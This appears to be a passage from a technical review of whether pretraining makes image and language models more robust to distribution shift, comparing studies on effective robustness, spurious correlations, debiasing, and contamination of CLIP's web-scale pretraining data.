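Even the *HEX* version "without pretraining" started from Qwen3-VL, a model already pretrained on images and text, so it was not trained from scratch. It skipped only the pretraining on robot data. A version with random initial weights would have had to learn to interpret images and follow instructions from about 100 demonstrations.

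Large language models are also hard to compare with from-scratch models. A matching from-scratch model would have the same number of weights, in the billions, but would start from random values and train only on the task data. A few thousand labelled reviews are far too few to learn a language from, so the model would do badly on both test sets. The gap between its two accuracies might then be small only because both were low.

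Many people also use large language models without any task training. There is then no task training set to define what counts as in-distribution.

Researchers can instead vary the pretraining, as in the comparison of BERT Large with RoBERTa or the *HEX* experiments with part of the data. This shows whether more or different pretraining helps, but not how a model would perform without any. Testing that is more practical with a small transformer and a large labelled dataset, because the from-scratch model may then reach a reasonable accuracy.

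### Mild and strong versions of the same shift

Most of these studies test each shift at a single strength. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, show why this can mislead. They added random noise to handwritten digits at ten strengths, trained small networks on clean and very slightly noisy digits, and tested them at every strength. For each training method, they picked the networks that did best at strength 4. Here are three of the methods:

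| Training method | Strength 4 | Strength 5 | Strength 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |

CAD and Mixup are both methods for making networks work in new domains. CAD is slightly ahead at noise strength 4, but Mixup leads by more than ten points at strength 6, so testing only at strength 4 would have led to the wrong choice for noisier images.

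Training on a strong shift doesn't always protect against a mild one. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also handled moderate noise. But when Li and colleagues rotated the digits instead, adding strongly rotated digits to the training data could make networks worse on slightly rotated ones.

Li and colleagues then compared pretrained networks, including CLIP, with randomly initialised networks of the same architecture. On clean digits, the two groups were about equally accurate. With the faintest noise, a CLIP ResNet-50 fell more than 40 points behind its from-scratch counterpart. When the digits were rotated, the pretrained networks were slightly worse at small and moderate angles but much better at large ones. Li and colleagues suspect that this kind of noise is very rare in the pretraining data, while rotated objects are more common.

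Because the networks were equally accurate on clean digits, this is close to a test of effective robustness, and the pretrained networks failed it badly under noise. An important flaw is that Li and colleagues trained every weight of the from-scratch networks but only a linear probe on the pretrained ones, so the pretrained encoders could not adapt to digits. Full fine-tuning might have given a different result.

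### The results by measure

Sorting the studies by what they measured removes much of the apparent disagreement. In the table, "matched" means the pretrained and from-scratch models had the same architecture.

| Measure | Study | Matched? | Result of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD performance | Wiles and colleagues | Yes | Higher on simple objects, no reliable gain on tumour or wildlife images |
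| OOD performance | Jeon and colleagues | Yes | Higher by 8 to 29 points |
| OOD performance | *nnFoundation* | Closely | Higher by 4.5 points |
| OOD performance | Bai and colleagues | Yes | Higher by 33 and 67 points, in few trials |
| Accuracy gap | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020 | No | Often smaller |
| Accuracy gap | *nnFoundation* | Closely | Smaller by about 0.6 points |
| Accuracy gap | Loza and colleagues | No baseline | Unknown |
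| OOD accuracy at equal in-distribution accuracy | Li and colleagues | Yes, but linear probes | Much lower under noise, higher under strong rotation |
| Calibration under shift | Roschewitz and colleagues | No | Better |

Strong evidence from several fields shows that pretrained models perform better out of distribution (OOD) than models trained from scratch. The evidence that they have a smaller gap between in-distribution and OOD performance is much weaker. The large differences in this gap come from comparisons of language models with different architectures, and the difference was small in the most closely matched comparison, which was in radiology.

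These studies provide the least evidence on effective robustness, and the earlier results from Taori et al. and Miller et al. are mixed. Cohen-Wang et al. used effective robustness to compare 78 from-scratch and 55 pretrained ImageNet models, and their results depend on the kind of shift. Wiles et al. and Jeon et al. each trained tens of thousands of models, more than enough to fit a baseline for many of their shifts. These baselines would show how much of pretraining's large out-of-distribution advantage remains when in-distribution accuracy is equal.

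## Why pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but not with biased training data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of pretraining depended heavily on the test set. On ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings of the ImageNet classes, some of their 55 pretrained models were far more accurate than predicted from the from-scratch baseline. On ImageNet-V2, no pretrained model had an effective robustness above 1.80 points. The largest model had a billion weights and was trained on two billion captioned images, so a lack of scale is unlikely to explain this result.

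Researchers have proposed a rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its training data, but does not undo what the model learns from a bias in that data. Pretraining should therefore help with out-of-support shifts, such as from photographs to drawings, but not with in-support shifts, such as when the link between animal and setting is reversed. Their own experiments fit the rule well. Other studies have found exceptions, mostly where the training data included a few counterexamples to the bias.

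### A theorem about starting weights

The theoretical argument uses logistic regression, which gives an input x the score w·x and converts it to a probability of the positive label, 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). With labels y of 1 or −1, the training loss is

L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−y w·x)).

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. Pretraining here means only the choice of starting weights, w₀.

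The theorem has two conditions. The training inputs must lie in a subspace W that is smaller than the whole space, so there is at least one direction in which every training input is zero. The loss must also have a minimum. This excludes data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, because larger weights would then always lower the loss. Under these conditions, and with a suitable step size, gradient descent ends at

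ŵ = w* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to W),

where w* lies in W and depends only on the training data.

The proof uses the fact that the gradient is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. Each step therefore changes the weights only within W and leaves their perpendicular part unchanged. Within W, the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so gradient descent reaches the same w* from any starting weights.

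Suppose the only training inputs are (1, 0), which is labeled positive 75% of the time, and (−1, 0), which is labeled negative 75% of the time. The best first weight is ln 3, or about 1.10, because it gives (1, 0) a 75% chance of being positive. The second coordinate is always zero, so training never changes the second weight.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Chance that (1, 0) is positive | Chance that (1, −1) is positive |
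|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.10, 0) | 75% | 75% |
| (0.3, 2) | (1.10, 2) | 75% | 29% |

The two models agree on the familiar input but disagree on the unfamiliar one. If the test data reversed the labels of (1, 0), both would fail equally, regardless of their starting weights.

The training data don't indicate which model is right about (1, −1). An inherited weight of 2 helps if it reflects something true of the new task and hurts otherwise. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a harmful case from Hadi Salman and colleagues (2022), in which a network was pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which does not. The network remained highly sensitive to tennis balls in the picture, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 did not show this sensitivity.

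### Artificial and natural shifts

Real networks are not logistic regressions, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule on four altered versions of ImageNet.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Class frequencies | Half the classes are rare | The other half are rare | In-support |
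| New tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

The baseline was a vision transformer trained from scratch and tested at many points during training. The experiment compared it with five fine-tuned models of the same architecture, three starting from CLIP and two from AugReg, a transformer pretrained on labelled images. The fine-tuned models had substantial effective robustness on the two out-of-support shifts and almost none on the two in-support shifts.

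This result held for most strengths of bias, except that pretraining did give some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this shift is close to out-of-support because random tints were so rare in training. But ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, so roughly 130 in each class still had a random tint. If that is few enough to count as close to out-of-support, the boundary between the two kinds of shift is vague.

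For natural shifts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used density ratios to divide three test sets into images that resemble ImageNet and images that don't. On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, the pretrained models' effective robustness was much higher on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones. Unfamiliar images also tend to be harder, which leaves more room for improvement, so the researchers reweighted them to match the difficulty of the familiar images. The difference shrank but remained large.

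The familiar group in ImageNet Sketch has only 162 of 50,889 images, so one model's accuracy on it has a standard error of up to four percentage points. ImageNet-V2 has much larger groups, and pretraining helped little on either its familiar or its unfamiliar images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-V2 may simply contain harder examples, in which case extrapolation is not the problem. This explanation is plausible, but it means the rule can only identify where a gain is possible and cannot predict one from the type of shift alone.

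### Correcting the bias separately

If pretraining and methods against bias fix different failures, combining them should help more than either alone. One such method is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced. It has two steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
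2. Freeze the encoder and retrain only the last layer on a small dataset in which every group, such as waterbirds on land, counts equally.

The method relies on the encoder having learned the right features even when the last layer gives too much weight to the wrong ones. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to tell waterbirds from landbirds, varying the proportion of birds on their usual background. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

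| Birds on their usual background in training | Test images with backgrounds | Test images with a plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background could recognise the birds once the backgrounds were removed. Pretraining may explain part of this, since ImageNet includes many birds, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other data with networks trained from scratch.

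Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) provide independent support in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18s on heavily biased data, except for the last layer, which they trained on unbiased data. This removed 67% to 80% of the extra error that the bias caused on three image tasks.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined DFR with pretraining on the satellite images from *WILDS*, where a classifier has to handle images from later years than its training data and do well in every region. They compared accuracy in the worst region against a baseline of 100 ResNet-50s trained from scratch. Fine-tuning a CLIP network and applying DFR each gave some effective robustness, and doing both gave the most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and combining them corrected most of the errors that either one corrected alone.

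However, DFR may have helped with unfamiliar images as well as with the imbalance between regions, because it retrained the last layer on out-of-distribution validation images.

Debiasing methods don't always add to the benefit of pretraining. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested them on UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, are both misleading clues to the type of car. With frozen CLIP features, most of the methods had lower worst-group accuracy than an ordinary linear classifier.

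Another option is to remove the bias from the training data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier of hair colour can use gender as a shortcut. Fine-tuning CLIP on CelebA gave very little effective robustness for the worst-performing group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then made a small dataset that paired photographs of women with copies in which an image-editing model had changed only the hair colour, from blond to dark or the reverse.

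Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 of these images gave high accuracy and high effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but needed many more images to approach CLIP's accuracy. CLIP also extrapolated better to men, although the 64 images showed only women. A simpler dataset with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women also worked, but less well.

The figure of 64 slightly understates the data required, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 such datasets, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. CLIP also started as a zero-shot classifier for the words "blond" and "non-blond", so it could presumably recognise blond hair before it saw any of these images. The experiment shows that a little clean data can be enough to adapt a model that already has the relevant features, but it is weaker evidence about tasks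 that are new to the model.

### Where the theorem does not carry over to networks

Taken literally, the theorem implies that pretrained and from-scratch models make the same predictions on familiar inputs and so have the same in-distribution accuracy. With real networks, pretraining often raises in-distribution accuracy. Logistic regression has fixed inputs, but pretraining changes the features that a network's encoder passes to its last layer, which can affect predictions on any input, familiar or not.

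The theorem's subspace also differs from the support of the data. In the two-dimensional example, the input (50, 0) is far outside the support of the training data, but both models give it the same score, so pretraining could not help with it.

Networks often violate the second condition too, because they fit their training data perfectly. If (1, 0) were always positive and (−1, 0) always negative, the first weight would keep growing during training while the second stayed at 2. Once the first weight passed 2, the model would classify (1, −1) as positive, so training for long enough would reverse the pretrained model's prediction for this input.

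The most interesting mismatch concerns counterexamples, such as outdoor cats when most training cats are indoors. Let the first coordinate be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the second 1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors. Suppose every training cat is indoors, (1, 1), and every training dog is outdoors, (−1, −1), with a few wrong labels so that the loss has a minimum. An outdoor cat, (1, −1), is perpendicular to all the training inputs, so its score depends only on the starting weights. If the training data include even a few outdoor cats, the inputs span the whole plane and the starting weights eventually make no difference. The theorem therefore predicts that pretraining matters only when the training data contain no counterexamples.

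### Learning from rare counterexamples

Language models show nearly the opposite pattern. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained models on MNLI, a dataset of 393,000 sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. In MNLI, the answer is usually yes when the sentences share most of their words. The HANS test set includes pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "the lawyer who called the judge left" does not imply "the judge left". A model that always predicts yes scores about 50% on HANS.

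Tu and colleagues ran a similar test on QQP, a set of question pairs where the task is to decide whether both questions mean the same thing. The test set PAWS contains pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings. All figures are accuracies averaged over five random seeds.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, from scratch | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
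| BERT Base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT Large, pretrained | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa Large, pretrained | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining helped a great deal on HANS but not at all on PAWS. The models in the first two rows have the same architecture, so the 12.6-point gain on HANS is due to pretraining. This gain doesn't measure effective robustness, because the model trained from scratch was also much worse on MNLI.

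MNLI contains counterexamples, including 727 pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. To find out whether these mattered, Tu and colleagues removed the "no" pairs with the most shared words. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, or about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models did no better on HANS than models trained from scratch. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not make the pretrained models worse.

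The counterexamples also took longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. PAWS seems to need more counterexamples than QQP provides. When Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 examples from each test set, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly to about 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex.

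Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that this is consistent with their rule. They compare it to the 90% tint experiment, where pretraining may have helped the model extrapolate from a few randomly tinted images. They think pretraining can help in this way to a limited extent but does not remove the underlying bias.

The reply explains the gains on HANS, though RoBERTa's 77.1% is more than a limited improvement on 50%. It doesn't explain why pretraining didn't help once the counterexamples were gone. Pairs that share most of their words but have the answer "no" were then unfamiliar, and pretraining is supposed to help with unfamiliar inputs. Two other results look similar. The pretrained network that never saw a bird on the wrong background scored 38.4% on its worst group, and in the ISOT audit a pretrained model relied on news outlets' house style when nothing in the training data contradicted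 it.

A likely reason is that these inputs are partly familiar. They share words, background or style with the training examples, and the patterns learned from those features lead to the wrong answer. Pretraining seems to help more when the training data contain no relevant pattern, as with upside-down photographs, than when they contain a misleading one.

### Newer tests on biased images

Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested pretraining with biased data in a closely matched comparison. They trained the same architectures from scratch and from ImageNet weights, on unbiased data and on data in which about 127 of every 128 images followed a misleading pattern. The pattern was gender in CelebA, the background in Waterbirds, and a faint digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the percentage of errors when the networks were tested on unbiased images.

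| Dataset and network | Unbiased training, from scratch | Unbiased training, pretrained | Biased training, from scratch | Biased training, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 21.4 | 19.4 |
| CelebA, VGG-11 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 20.5 | 21.3 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 36.7 | 18.2 |
| Waterbirds, VGG-11 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 35.2 | 25.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 35.1 | 11.3 |
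| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 46.1 | 29.2 |

On CelebA, pretraining made little difference, as the rule predicts. On the other two datasets, it greatly reduced the damage from the bias. The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the rule, because VGG-11 did equally well with and without pretraining when trained on unbiased data, so the pretrained network's advantage was not simply due to being better at the task. However, these are raw error rates, and measuring effective robustness would also require each network's accuracy on test images with the bias.

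The difference between datasets may come from what the networks learned in pretraining. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes and covers most of the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10, but it has no classes for hair colour.

A theory of shortcuts by Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, points to one way this could work. They study a linear network trained on clusters of examples, such as dark cats and light cats. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the weight that the trained network gives to a cluster's direction has size

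πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. Let m = 1. If v is also 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05, so the common cluster dominates. If v is 0.001, both weights are close to 1. Nothing in the formula refers to pretraining, but an encoder that already groups similar images tightly could make rare examples count for more. The theory covers only linear networks, so this is a possible mechanism and not an established one.

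Pretraining does not always make a model much more robust, even when the model can already recognise the classes. CLIP could presumably recognise blond hair, yet fine-tuning it on the whole of CelebA gave little effective robustness. The pretrained models in the tint experiments could also recognise many of ImageNet's objects, but pretraining gave no benefit when half the training images had a misleading tint. With that many counterexamples, a network trained from scratch may be able to learn just as much from the task data.

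### Larger models and a different training objective

Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models or more pretraining data will not overcome bias in the task data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined a related question by testing 194 image-and-text models zero-shot, so any bias came from pretraining.

Larger models tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, with a Spearman correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy correlated more strongly with the amount of pretraining data, at 0.41.

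Data quality also seemed to matter. Models trained on one filtered dataset of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, but that claim is too strong because the two sets of models may also differ in architecture and training method.

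Changing the training objective can reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts without any pretraining. An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given an input, and can stop learning once a shortcut predicts the labels well. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the distribution of inputs in each class, and uses Bayes' rule to choose the label with the largest p(x|y)p(y). It has to model the whole input, including the parts that an ordinary classifier can ignore when it relies on a shortcut.

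In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built such classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a photograph, they add noise to it many times, have the model predict the noise under each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest error. For text, they used a language model that starts from a label and predicts the words that follow. They trained both kinds of classifier from scratch. In the table, "shifted" means accuracy on the worst group, on new data, or on the worst group in new data.

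| Dataset | Ordinary, in-distribution | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, in-distribution | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Dutch tumour data | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic online comments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better under every shift. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, they were on the same trend line as the ordinary classifiers, so their advantage there was accompanied by higher in-distribution accuracy. On CelebA and the online comments, they were above the line, which means they had effective robustness. The tumour results were too noisy to tell whether they were above the line.

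The image classifiers used a pretrained component to compress the photographs, which could have given them an unfair advantage. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple statistical compression fitted to each dataset, results improved on two of three datasets but fell from 79.4% to 61.7% on Waterbirds. The classifiers are also slow, since they must process each photograph about 100 times for every possible label.

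Li and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA. Pretraining improved its worst-group accuracy, but it still had lower effective robustness than the generative classifier trained from scratch. An ordinary classifier trained from scratch on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people needed much less compute than the generative one and came close to its worst-group accuracy, with 68.9% against 69.4%. It was also nearly three percentage points more accurate in-distribution.

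## Whether the test data were already in the pretraining data

Much of the evidence that pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs comes from testing CLIP and similar models on drawings. Drawings are unfamiliar to a network trained only on ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, many of them drawings. The same test set can therefore be OOD relative to the task data but not the pretraining data, and a good score on it may show only that the model was trained on similar pictures.

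Sample contamination means that the pretraining data contain test examples or near-copies of them. Domain contamination means that they contain the same kind of input as the test set, even if no test example is among them. For example, if a test set includes a drawing of a spaniel, a cropped copy of that drawing in the pretraining data is sample contamination, while a million other drawings of dogs, cats and teapots are domain contamination. Deleting the copy does not remove the domain contamination.

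### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP also has high effective robustness on drawings and on objects in unusual settings. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of this robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions, the written class descriptions used in testing, and the contrastive objective, which gives matching images and captions similar features.

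Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues had already ruled out training set size with their experiments on random subsets. To test the effect of the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images from Flickr. They trained a CLIP model on the images with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. Both models followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP.

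They then tried the reverse, removing most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP does become robust. They took a network pretrained on 15 million YFCC images without captions and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the OOD test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

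The last two possible causes also failed to explain the robustness. Some class descriptions raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness.

That leaves the training distribution. Fang and colleagues describe CLIP's data as more diverse, but their experiments don't show which property of the data matters. A network might learn more general features from varied data, or the data might simply include the test domains.

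### Removing near-copies of the test images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet Sketch, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had nothing similar in LAION, and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate there.

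That difference need not come from the duplicates, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more often copied. The researchers therefore changed the training data:

1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, using the similarity of CLIP features.
2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that one.
3. Train CLIP from scratch on what remains.

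If the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch had a similarity of 0.6, the researchers removed every LAION image whose similarity to that sketch was above 0.6. The pruned collection was therefore no closer to the test set than ImageNet was. To save computation, they used a version of LAION with about 200 million images, which they had already deduplicated, and added ImageNet to it.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted 8.3 million images similar to ImageNet Sketch from CLIP's pretraining data, which lowered the model's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. Deleting 5.7 million images similar to ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that dataset from 72.9% to 69.5%. The CLIP model trained without the sketch-like images still had an effective robustness of about 30 points, because a model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would get about 14% of the sketches right. They concluded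 that near-copies explain little of CLIP's performance, and that it learns more general features from large and varied data.

The first part of that conclusion is well supported, but the second goes further than the experiment, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They deleted dog sketches that resembled those in the test set, but sketches of other things remained. Removing a whole domain would have required a classifier that could recognise it and a decision about borderline cases such as tattoos.

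### Removing whole styles

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine textures, as photographs do. Renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, have flat or simplified textures. Ambiguous images are mixtures or unclear cases, such as a tattoo on a visible hand. One person labelled the LAION images. When two others relabelled 3,000 of them, the majority vote matched the original label 93% of the time.

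The researchers trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION images and used 3,000 each for validation and testing. The best at finding natural images was a CLIP network fine-tuned to choose among the three labels. The best at finding renditions used density ratios, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to sort test images. The researchers set each classifier's threshold high enough that 98% of the validation images it accepted were classified correctly. At these thresholds, the classifiers accepted only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions. The resulting sets were still large, with 57 million images in LAION-Natural and 16 million in LAION-Rendition.

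Of the 1,000 labelled images from DomainNet's paintings, 101 were natural and 104 were ambiguous. The researchers therefore also cleaned the test sets, running the same classifiers on each and keeping only images that clearly belonged to its domain.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. These are the average accuracies on five cleaned test sets of natural images and seven of renditions:

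| Training data (57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained on LAION-Natural, which excludes renditions, was less than half as accurate on renditions as a model trained on the random sample. It was slightly more accurate on natural images, so LAION-Natural isn't just a worse training set.

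LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous images that make up much of the random sample, but their absence alone doesn't explain the low accuracy of models trained on it. The training set in the second row lacks them too, and adding clear renditions was enough to raise accuracy from 17.8% to 40.8%. More photographs don't seem to solve the problem either. On most rendition test sets, models trained on natural images had about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on random samples, and this ratio was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images.

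The classifiers also show why the 2023 pruning had so little effect. Before pruning, at least 7.9% of the images (about 16 million) were renditions. After pruning for all six of its test sets, at least 6.4% (about 12 million) still were. About three quarters of the clearly identifiable renditions had survived, which was evidently enough for CLIP to learn the style.

Some transfer from photographs remained, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above the 0.5% at most that guessing would give on test sets with 200 or more classes. A model trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. On three test sets of natural images (ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A), CLIP had about the same effective robustness whether it trained on LAION-Natural or on the full mixture.

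Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". This is too strong, because drawings in the training data can't explain CLIP's advantage on natural images. A different overlap between training and test data might explain it, since LAION presumably contains plenty of photographs with strange angles and backgrounds, which the study did not remove.

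The study also did not match the mix of objects between its natural and rendition sets, so a few classes may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to style. A few renditions probably remained in LAION-Natural, in which case true transfer from photographs is even lower than 17.8%.

The diversity of the pretraining data may matter as well as its overlap with the test data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP on controlled sets of domains and found that it needed a variety of them to generalise to a new domain or to a new combination of domain and class. But in some cases, CLIP did worse on unseen classes in a domain that was partly included in its training data than on a domain that was left out entirely.

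### Distortions designed to be unfamiliar

Retraining CLIP for every question takes a lot of compute, so an alternative is to build test images that the web is unlikely to contain. The blur, noise and compression in ImageNet-C were new to networks trained on ImageNet, but they are common online. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six stranger distortions and applies each to ImageNet validation photographs at five strengths. The task has 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time.

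They tested 58 models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds in a laboratory. The table compares the best person on each distortion with two of the models. ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. EVA-G is much larger, was pretrained on far more data, and has the highest overall score among the models for which the study gives detailed results.

| Distortion | What it does | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | Best person |
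|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 28.0% | 48.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short vertical strokes | 18.8% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the image and its colours sideways | 20.8% | 70.8% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 23.4% | 97.2% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 40.4% |
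| Stickers | Covers the image with pieces of other photographs | 7.0% | 53.4% | 35.7% |
| Average | | 19.9% | 67.5% | 55.2% |

Many recent models score about equally well on ImageNet-C but differ widely on LAION-C. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, while people averaged 47.0%. If the distortions are new to EVA-G, its scores are evidence that it generalises substantially beyond familiar inputs.

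Li and colleagues give three reasons to think LAION-C's corruptions are new. Searching LAION for ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turned up similar images. The Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of features, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C but only about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. LAION-C was also harder for models than ImageNet-C.

The distance shows that LAION-C is less typical of LAION than ImageNet-C is, but it can't rule out that LAION contains images like those in LAION-C, because a few million unusual pictures would hardly change the averages of a very large collection. Photomosaics and glitch art are established styles, so LAION probably contains some of both.

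Difficulty is weaker evidence that a test set is OOD. The reasoning is that a test set which models nearly solve is either familiar or easy to generalise to, so a harder one is more likely to be OOD. But an image can also be hard because the distortion has destroyed the object. Li and colleagues also chose the distortions partly for their difficulty, and set the highest strength so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess, so low scores at that strength were part of the design. Moreover, no model can ever demonstrate that it generalises if a high score counts as evidence that the test was familiar.

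A fine-tuning experiment helps distinguish images that are unfamiliar to a model from images that are too distorted to classify. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based model on over 336,000 photographs with the same distortions. On the strongest vertical lines, its accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the images had kept most of the information and the model had lacked training on images like them. On the strongest mosaics, it rose only from 14.7% to 47.7%, which suggests that much of the information was gone. The results for shapes and stickers are hard to interpret because the study's averages don't match its figures for each distortion strength.

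The comparison with people is similarly complicated, because some of EVA-G's biggest advantages are on the two distortions that cover the object. Stickers hide between 66% and 92% of it, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use the visible background instead, so a correct answer may not mean that the model recognised the object. They also suggest that masked pretraining, in which a network fills in hidden parts of images, may help. Covered objects would then be familiar from the training method, even if no web image looked like them. Masked pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT v2, which also used it, scored only about 12% on the images covered with shapes.

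### Coverage and generalisation

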